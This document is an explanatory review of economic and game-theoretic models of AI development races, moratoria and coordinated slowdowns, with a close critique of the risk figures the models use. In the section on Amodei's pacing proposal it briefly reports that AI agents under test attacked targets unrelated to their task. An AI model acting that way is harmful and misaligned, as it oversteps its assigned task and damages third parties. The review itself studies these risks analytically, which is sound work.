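In simulated AI races, some companies were made to play SAFE regardless of the consequences, starting with the best connected. In short races, a small minority of these committed companies greatly reduced unsafe play where it was harmful, and slowed innovation only gradually where it was not. In long races, a single committed company in the largest hub (0.1% of the population) was usually enough to turn everyone SAFE, even where the companies would have earned more by taking risks. Regulators could therefore concentrate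 on a few influential firms. However, the simulated networks that produced these large effects had many small followers, whereas the leading AI developers are a handful of companies that all compete with each other, which is closer to the original model.

### People and language models in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment in which pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development. The experiment used the market payoffs of the 2019 model, with no chance of discovery. A race lasted at least five rounds and then ended with probability 20% after each further round, so participants didn't know which round would be the last. The leader won a prize of 100, and only a winner could suffer the setback.

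The researchers also built an evolutionary model of their game. When players strongly imitate higher earners (β = 2), the model predicts unsafe play in 99% of moves at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60%, and 2% at 90%. Unsafe play among human participants did not collapse in this way. The model fits their behavior best at β = 0.01, where a player copies someone whose payoff is 50 higher only 62% of the time. This fit is a weak test of the model, because the researchers adjusted two parameters to match three groups.

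The sharp lines between the zones therefore appear only if companies closely copy successful strategies. The participants were members of the public recruited online, 44% of them in South Africa. Executives with advisers might copy more consistently, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the same game. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. People averaged 56%, close to GPT-5.4-nano, but played differently. They were spread over all eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified, whereas each model tended to repeat a few, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the eleven.

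Some language models may not have been playing the game as intended. Pham and colleagues asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. They also presented the game to it through several different stories, with the two moves labelled P and Q. The choice of story shifted its rate of unsafe play by as much as 34 percentage points when P was the safe move, but made no difference when Q was.

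In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 20% of moves when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the model played unsafe more often when leading than when last. Language models are an inexpensive way to find out whether a game's instructions are ambiguous, but these results don't justify using them as substitutes for executives.

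### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms work out their best strategy instead of copying others. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. One explanation is that the resources a firm puts into safety protect the outcome only if that firm reaches AGI first, which happens half the time with two equal firms and one time in ten with ten.

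The catastrophe harms every firm, whoever causes it, so each gains if its rivals take more care. A firm may therefore want to commit to a slower and safer programme. If the commitment is convincing, its rivals have less reason to fear being overtaken and can move resources into safety too. The firm gains only through its rivals' response, so a promise it could quietly drop achieves nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work over the long term.

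In the model, firms race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In a hypothetical race among four firms, there is a 40% chance that AGI ends in a disaster in which every firm loses 20, including any that stayed out. The winner gets 10 if there is no disaster, so even the winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A fifth firm expects −8 if it stays out. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 − 8 = −6.8, a smaller loss. It would stay out only if joining raised the risk of disaster above about 45%.

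The −8 appears in both sums, so it drops out of the firm's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same cancellation to show why firms would race at a loss when coming second is so bad that waiting has little value. The terms cancel completely only if a firm's own entry adds no danger, which is doubtful when only two or three firms are racing.

Bueno de Mesquita uses this result to explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the technology. Rules that bind everyone would free them from a race they don't want. But leaders could also behave this way because they trust their own company more than its rivals, or because they expect regulation to burden smaller competitors, and the model can't distinguish between these motives.

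Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine four policies: consolidation into fewer firms, limits on resources such as computing power, devices that make commitments binding, and a publicly funded project that puts safety first. Each helps in some conditions, but limits on resources are the least dependable. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because they leave room for safety work alongside development, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with two or three developers.

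### Whether more competitors make AI riskier

Han and colleagues also found that SAFE spreads less readily when more teams compete. A larger race is more likely to include at least one careless team, which beats the careful ones, so the line above which SAFE spreads moves up. If every number of careful rivals is equally likely, that line rises from 0.78 with two companies to about 0.94 with five at *s* = 1.5, while the lower line stays at 0.33. In the 2013 race model, too, more teams usually meant more risk.

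Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite result a year before co-writing the AGI paper. In this model, every firm ends up with a product and chooses how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest restrictions pass an unknown threshold. A firm that is more careful than the most reckless one weakens its own product without reducing the danger. All firms therefore settle on the same level of restriction, and the firm that most wants to win determines which levels are stable.

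More firms can make this race safer because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field. The pressure on firms to loosen their restrictions is

α(*N* − 1)*v* / (*N*(*N* + *v*)),

where *N* is the number of firms, *v* is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly a better product affects the chance of winning. Firms stop loosening only where the chance of survival falls steeply enough to outweigh this pressure. The table gives the pressure for α = 1.

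| Firms | Winning worth a tenth of the loss | Winning worth as much as the loss | Winning worth ten times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.450 |

Two firms are the worst case only if their leaders value winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe. Polborn sets a similar condition, that the prize be relatively small. If leaders value winning ten times as much as avoiding a catastrophe, four or ten firms are more reckless than two.

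The models differ in the effect of a new competitor. In Polborn's model, it reduces everyone's gain from recklessness. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it spreads a fixed pool of resources more thinly, and in that of Han and colleagues, it may be the careless team that wins. Polborn's model seems to fit companies that sell competing products and share a market, and the other two fit a race with one decisive winner. Which of these AGI will resemble is a question for people who know the technology and the industry, who disagree.

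In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition sometimes leads firms to deploy too early to gain an advantage, and sometimes leads them to hold back to learn from a rival's experience what is safe. A race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are closely related.

### Advice that holds in both models

Companies can copy successful strategies only when there are many companies and many races, because a company has to see how a strategy turned out before adopting it. Models based on copying therefore suit a series of product launches. If a race to AGI happens only once, nobody can copy the winner, so the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms calculate their strategies, describes it better. But firms must understand the risks well enough to calculate, and the human experiment gives some reason to doubt that people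 do.

Enforceable commitments work well whether firms are assumed to calculate their best move or to copy each other. A credible commitment slows rivals that calculate. Among firms that copy, punishing those that break a voluntary commitment reduces unsafe behavior without discouraging useful risk-taking. The experiment gives this some support, since people were more likely to switch to the safe option after their opponent had chosen it.

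A careful developer that others can't ignore also helps in both main models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a public project could fill this role, and Cimpeanu and colleagues assign it to a well-connected company. In Polborn's model such a developer would make no difference, because the danger depends only on the least careful firm. Reducing the number of firms helps in both main models, but not always in Polborn's. A uniform limit on speed or computing power can backfire in either main model.

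Applying the advice requires numbers that none of these researchers measured. Engineers could estimate *s* from project schedules. If safety work takes a third of development time, *s* is 1.5. If it takes a tenth, *s* is about 1.1. At that value, the dilemma zone covers disaster risks from 0.10 to 0.70.

The disaster risk, *r*, is harder to estimate. In the model, *r* is the chance that a company loses its gains by skipping safety altogether. The probability that Saeri and colleagues report for catastrophe from competitive dynamics can't serve as *r*, because it refers to harm to society from the whole field by 2030. A panel would have to estimate *r* separately, along with the share of the damage that would fall on outsiders.

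Real detection rates matter most when the race is long. With the 2019 payoffs and a disaster risk of 50%, SAFE spreads once regulators or whistleblowers expose about one in six unsafe steps. At a risk of 10%, they must expose 44%. Former inspectors and auditors could judge which rate is realistic. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues expects companies to release models even when they know serious harm is likely, as car and chemical makers have done. The history of those industries might provide a first estimate of how often outsiders find out in time.

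## A moratorium model that takes its risk figure from expert surveys

Han and colleagues left others to supply the chance of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes its figure from surveys of AI researchers. In its model, two powers such as the United States and China choose between racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI) and joining a moratorium. Most of the seven researchers who wrote the paper are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

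The model is meant to refute the claim that a moratorium always goes against a country's own interest. One plausible counter-example is enough to do that, and the model provides many. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a popular version of the paper from Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, stresses that it is not predicting a pause. But it argues that the conditions for one may be closer than people think, and that claim depends on the numbers used in the model.

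### How the model works

The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better it is to win than to lose. The cost of lost control, C, uses a scale on which a safe victory is worth 1, so a C of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The fourth quantity, σ, is technological uncertainty.

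A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries get −C. A country that pauses has a safety level *s* of 1, which means no risk. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

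Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same formula, with σ as the inverse of decisiveness. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but somebody always wins in their equations, so σ measures how much luck matters.

A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − *s*)/σ. With *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, which raises an evenly matched country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

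Comparing the payoffs gives two thresholds for each country. In both, P is now that country's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the country does best to pause as well when

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

C ≥ *s*W(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. The Trust world lies between the two thresholds. It is a stag hunt in which each country pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will. At C = 2, each country has to be 79% confident.

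The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only if one country is clearly ahead. Suppose the lead is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning on equal terms. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. With these settings, Subversion is impossible for any lead below about 0.13.

A smaller winner's advantage or more luck makes pausing easier. For two equal countries, reducing W to 0.7 moves the Trust world to between 0.8 and 5.9, and doubling σ moves it to between 0.8 and 2.2.

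### A moratorium with a winner

When both countries pause in this model, one of them still builds ASI and collects the full prize, so the moratorium resembles development with every possible precaution rather than a halt. This is why Roussel and colleagues can write that the leader loses nothing by being safe in Safe Harmony. With a lead of 0.2, it keeps its 88% chance of victory, whereas under a real halt it couldn't use that lead.

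A real halt is also harder to sustain. Suppose the halt leaves both countries without ASI, and each values that outcome at 0.5, the same as an even chance of winning. If a country that breaks the halt is then sure to build ASI first, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. The halt is stable only if C is above 2.3, compared with 1.6 in the original model. If each country values the halt at 0.3, the threshold is 3.7.

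The lower threshold also depends on the assumption that pausing removes all risk. It would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 if ASI built during a joint pause still had a 5% chance of escaping control.

Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications:

- Countries choose only once, although in reality they could respond to each other as ASI came closer.
- The model has two players, and more would probably leave less room for a moratorium.
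- Countries can only race or pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option of continuing with more attention to safety, but their "pause" already comes close to that.
- Both countries know the size of the gap between them. Uncertainty about it would probably help, as in the 2013 race model.
- Both put the same cost on losing control.
- Each government acts as a single agent, although an American president, for instance, also has to think about the next election.
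- The race ends with the first ASI, although the loser might go on to build its own.

The assumption of a shared cost matters most for the chances of a deal, because here too a single government that doubts the danger can start a race. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* raised a different objection, that China mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry and that the race is largely an American idea. A country with those aims would put little value on winning, but the model gives both countries the same value for winning, W.

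### Where the 15% comes from

Katzke and Futerman assumed a 10% risk of losing control, while Roussel and colleagues justify their 15% in a footnote. They acknowledge that median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but argue that the probability of catastrophe in a wider sense is significantly higher. They cite a survey by Grace and colleagues, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and an earlier survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They conclude that 15% is an "evidence-based estimate of the tail risk".

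The first figure is a share of people, not a probability of disaster. If 45 out of 100 researchers see at least a 10% risk, the average across all 100 could be anywhere from 4.5% to about 50%. It is 4.5% if those 45 answer exactly 10% and the rest answer zero, and about 50% if the 45 are certain of disaster and the rest answer just under 10%.

The second figure comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey that began in 2012. It is an average probability, but it adds 13% for outcomes that are "on balance bad" to 18% for those that are "extremely bad". Only the second category refers to an existential catastrophe. The average for that category was 18% and 24% in the two groups that Müller and Bostrom call theoretical, but 6% and 8% in the two technical groups. They wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception, not to get well-founded predictions".

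The claim that loss of control is much likelier than the 5% median suggests also has a problem, because the question behind that median asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which already covers permanent loss of control. When Grace and colleagues asked other researchers about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The outcome with a specified cause can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause, so the difference is probably another effect of wording or of who answered.

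A better defence of 15% than the one in the footnote is that the mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. If a government gives each researcher equal weight and the speed gained by racing is fixed, the mean is the right number for calculating expected payoffs. By that measure, 15% is about right as a summary of what AI researchers said in 2023.

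But the model needs the chance that a country loses control if it races and wins. The researchers' survey answers covered every possible future, including those in which nobody builds ASI or everyone is careful, so the risk in a race could be higher than the survey suggests. Saeri and colleagues came closer with their two scenarios. Even in the scenario with efforts to reduce risk, their panel gave five risks, including dangerous AI capabilities, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

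The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the question from Grace and colleagues. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. With a 50% risk, the lower threshold is about zero, so a mutual pause would be stable for almost any level of harm from losing control.

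### What happens when the number changes

The next table shows the payoffs for two equal countries with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, at two levels of risk.

| Risk from racing | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

At a risk of 15%, the game is a stag hunt and a mutual pause is possible. At 5%, the median survey answer, it is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. The switch comes at about 11%. Only the survey-based risk figure differs between the two cases, while the countries and how much they fear losing control stay the same.

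The risk figure also determines how much speed a country gains by racing. When the risk falls from 15% to 5%, B falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so racing is safer but less useful. That makes sense if the risk is lower because racing countries skip fewer precautions. If researchers give a low figure because they think the technology itself is fairly safe, there is no reason for the speed gain to shrink. The last column of the next table therefore keeps B at 1.5.

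| Risk | Where the figure comes from | Trust world (values of C) | Trust world with speed gain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Grace and colleagues, median for extinction or disempowerment | 2.9 to 5.2 | 6.8 to 32 |
| 9% | Grace and colleagues, mean for "extremely bad" outcomes | 2.3 to 6.4 | 3.3 to 17 |
| 15% | Roussel and colleagues | 1.6 to 8.9 | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| 19.4% | Grace and colleagues, mean for inability to control AI | 1.2 to 11 | 1.0 to 6.2 |
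| 31% | Müller and Bostrom, mean for all bad outcomes | 0.5 to 23 | 0.3 to 2.9 |

If the speed gain is fixed, a lower risk makes pausing much harder to justify. At a 5% risk, the harm from losing control must be nearly seven times the value of winning for even a mutual pause to be stable.

Strangely, at the upper threshold of the original version, a more dangerous race can make a country less willing to pause alone, because a more reckless rival is also a faster one. At a risk of 5%, a country with C = 6 pauses whatever its rival does, but at 15% it pauses only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

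The model would be more informative if experts separately estimated the chance of losing control of a hastily built system and the time saved by skipping precautions, though governments will act on their own estimates.

### Whether perceived risk is rising

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C is rising, so a moratorium is becoming more plausible if everything else stays the same. They don't estimate C itself. As evidence, they cite the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the statement two months later that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite polls, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November, and the international network of AI safety institutes agreed in Seoul in May 2024.

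Nearly all of this dates from 2023 and 2024, and a single poll can't show a trend. Roussel and colleagues also wrongly report that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. In the April 2023 article they cite, YouGov gives 46% for AI, and the 43% refers to concern about human extinction from any cause.

Later polls can be used to check the trend. YouGov (2023) repeated the question about AI that November. MarketingProfs reports YouGov's result for late 2024, and YouGov published two more in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good.

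| Year | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | – |
| 2022 | – | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 36% | 51% | – |
| 2025 | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | – | 52% | 39% |

Concern jumped between late 2022 and mid-2023, just after ChatGPT launched, and has not risen steadily since. The survey of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues rely on doesn't show a rise either. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while their answers to the questions about extinction hardly changed.

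YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are now concerned that AI could end humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A Republican government may therefore feel little pressure from its own voters on this issue.

Public worry doesn't necessarily become a government priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a 2026 poll in which 27% of American voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

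The institutions Roussel and colleagues cite have also changed. China-US Focus notes that President Trump rescinded Biden's order. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes how the safety institutes' work has narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment. This narrowing is only partly evidence against Roussel and colleagues, because cybersecurity and alignment are the topics closest to loss of control.

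The evidence for rising concern was stronger by the autumn of 2026, after the paper appeared. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported a White House announcement that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Days later, however, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with the White House that week, but the terms described in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* cover internal controls and outside audits and do not limit the pace of development.

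The perceived winner's advantage may be high too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and that most think the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 73% put safe development ahead of staying in the lead. In the model, a rise in W can cancel the effect of a rise in C. For two equal countries, increasing W from 0.7 to 1 raises the lower threshold from 0.8 to 1.6.

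Even where people worry more, C may not have risen. Extinction is no worse than it was in 2021, so these people have probably come to think it more likely. In the model, that would raise the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues hold fixed, and a higher risk doesn't have the same effect as a higher cost.

### The four worlds in a newspaper column

In September 2026, Aditya Sinha, a public policy commentator, used the model in The New Indian Express to judge a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development while tightening controls on chip exports to China. Sinha called the proposal "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China won't stop and tries to prevent China from overtaking. According to Sinha, the model shows that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips.

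That is correct but incomplete. In the earlier example, increasing the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the cost at which the laggard would pause from 3.6 to 4.1, so the laggard is slightly harder to persuade. But its chance of winning by racing falls from 38% to 8%, and the overall risk of disaster falls from about 6% to 1%. In the model, then, export controls make Subversion much less dangerous but don't end it. The calculation assumes that the controls change only the capability gap and don't, for example, make the two countries more hostile.

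Sinha also infers from remarks by Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Washington puts W at its maximum of 1, which leaves the least room for an agreement. Even then, two equal countries can sustain a mutual pause if C is above 1.6. A politician's remark is also weaker evidence for a parameter than a survey. Sinha describes the 15% as a survey median, although Grace and colleagues report medians of 5% and 10%.

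The column's most general objection is that a large enough harm justifies any pause, and that the people who want the pause decide how large the harm is. The equations support the first point, since even with a risk of only 1% and the speed gain fixed, a country that considers losing control 200 times as bad as winning is good should pause even if its rival races. Someone who thinks extinction is that bad could accept this result, but would need good evidence that the risk is 1% rather than one in a million.

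## Two 2026 models of rivals slowing down together

Sinha was criticising *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, which called for companies to slow the growth of AI capability without halting it. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Under his proposal, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which his own company, Anthropic, promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and speed limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Donald Trump rejected it, and according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered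 the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favoured preparing for a slowdown but were unsure that its benefits would outweigh its costs.

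Much of the debate was about the worry that whoever slows down will be overtaken. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Amodei had said in January that it would be better for the world if everyone paused, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with those remarks.

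Two other models from 2026 give conditions under which rivals could slow down together anyway. One is about companies and has no end point, while the other is about states and ends when AGI arrives.

### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. The hazard is the chance per year of this disaster, given that it hasn't happened yet. It may grow with the distance above the threshold. Because a racing firm moves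 faster than the threshold, firms that have reached it can stay safe only by developing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits of exp(α*A* − β*B*). Racing raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both race, unless there is a disaster.

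In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Suppose *g* is 0.6, α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, and two equally capable firms start on the threshold. Their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 6% if both pace. Pacing costs them 4 percentage points of growth and removes the whole hazard, λ, so both gain from it if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, or 4% a year.

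Present values give the same answer. With a discount rate *r* of 15%, permanent pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times current yearly profits, or about 11.1 times. Permanent racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times current yearly profits, which is 14.3 times at a hazard λ of 2%, 11.1 at 4% and 9.1 at 6%.

A hazard of 4% a year adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. Firms in the model would accept that risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

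### Three regions

The 4% comes from comparing two joint outcomes, but each firm controls only its own speed. Whether pacing or racing can last depends on what one firm would gain by switching, which gives two cutoffs.

A firm that stops pacing and races can't fall behind, whatever its rival does, so it earns at least as much as it would if both raced. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, nothing can keep the firms pacing. If joint pacing is worth more, the firms can sustain it with a trigger strategy like the one in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, in which any departure starts a permanent race. The rival responds immediately, so a firm that cheats only brings about the joint race. The cutoff for pacing is therefore the same 4% as in the joint comparison, but only because the firms see each other's progress without delay. OpenAI's rules contain a milder version of this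 threat. Rodriguez reports that since 2025 they have allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

The cutoff for racing is higher. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. By slowing from full speed to 0.6, the leader gives up 0.4 × 25% = 10% a year in profit growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The rival's speed is the same either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, here 10%, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

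In the example, only racing can last at hazards below 4%, only pacing can last above 10%, and either can last in between. In that middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone, much as in a stag hunt.

The claims about the outer regions are weaker than they look. At high hazards, two firms that are level could still be stuck in a race, because if one slowed, the other would take the lead and the danger would stay the same. Fudenberg and Koh rule out constant racing there by requiring each firm's plan to be its best reply in every situation that could arise, including when it is ahead. At low hazards, their proof that every equilibrium is a permanent race covers only firms that care little about the future. In the example, the proof would apply only if the discount rate and the hazard added up to more than 85% a year.

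Firms give up less by pacing when safety progresses faster. If *g* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 5%. When the hazard grows with distance past the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable and apply the same cutoffs. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because racing firms pull ahead of the threshold slowly and the danger stays small for a long time.

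### Starting late or unequal

Firms already above the threshold have to pause until it catches up, and their existing systems stay dangerous in the meantime. With a hazard of 6% in the example, two evenly matched firms would pause for at most 1.8 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. Delay can therefore rule out a slowdown that the firms would have accepted earlier.

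If one firm is ahead, the pacing equilibrium lets the other race until it catches up. At a hazard of 6%, a leader at the threshold would accept this if its lead were less than about 1.6 years of full-speed development, a gap the rival would need about four years to close. With a larger lead, the leader would keep racing.

Amodei's plan for keeping the American lead includes stronger protection against model theft as well as the chip controls that Sinha discussed, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that insists on keeping its lead cannot be part of the pacing equilibrium. The plan avoids this problem only if export controls slow the follower, whereas both firms in the model have the same top speed.

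*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress (81% at the start) comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Gan calculated the 81% from the assumed lag and catch-up time rather than measuring it.

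Pacing isn't necessarily the best arrangement for firms, either. If *r* + λ is less than α, as in the example with a 6% hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that gives both firms higher payoffs than pacing. The firms take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. Cooperation that raises profits can therefore leave the public exposed to danger.

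### Hidden capabilities

Companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag of *L* years between building a model and deploying it. A model becomes visible to rivals, earns money and creates danger only when its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly races can gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds, and it then keeps that lead. In the example, a lag of one year gives a lead of 0.4, which raises the cheating firm's later profits by about 6% compared with a level race.

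The table shows how long the lag can be before cheating pays, for the same numbers.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | none |
| 5% | 39% | 1.9 years |
| 6% | 45% | 4.1 years |
| 8% | 55% | 10.4 years |
| 12% | 70% | any |

These lags are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every rate, including the discount rate, were four times as high, two racing firms' profits would grow at 40% a year. The cutoffs would rise to 16% and 40%, and the lags would shrink to a quarter of their length. At a hazard of 20%, pacing would then survive a lag of just under six months.

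Musk's idea of pacing looks unhelpful from this point of view. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding lengthens the lag before rivals learn whether a company has raced ahead. Fudenberg and Koh instead suggest that companies commit to revealing internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

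Their assumption that a model is harmless until its developer deploys it is doubtful. The agents that Amodei worries about did their damage during a test. If secret development is itself dangerous, a developer that cheats takes on part of the risk earlier, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive than in the table. But the rival and the public would face a danger they couldn't see.

### Restraint between states until AGI arrives

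In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Sytsma and Moon (2026) model two states that cannot directly observe whether the other is keeping an agreement. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what domestic policy already requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

Domestic oversight determines what a rival can check. A government that doesn't know who owns the large data centres on its territory can't prove that none of them is training a forbidden model, even if it is complying. Sytsma and Moon therefore want governments to treat registers of computing power, licences, facility audits and incident reports as part of national security. An agreement needs both states to be open, so its chances depend on the one that finds openness more burdensome. They suggest easing that state's burden through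 technical help or shared monitoring. A state that doubts its rival will open up has little reason to become transparent itself, so both can remain opaque even though both would prefer restraint.

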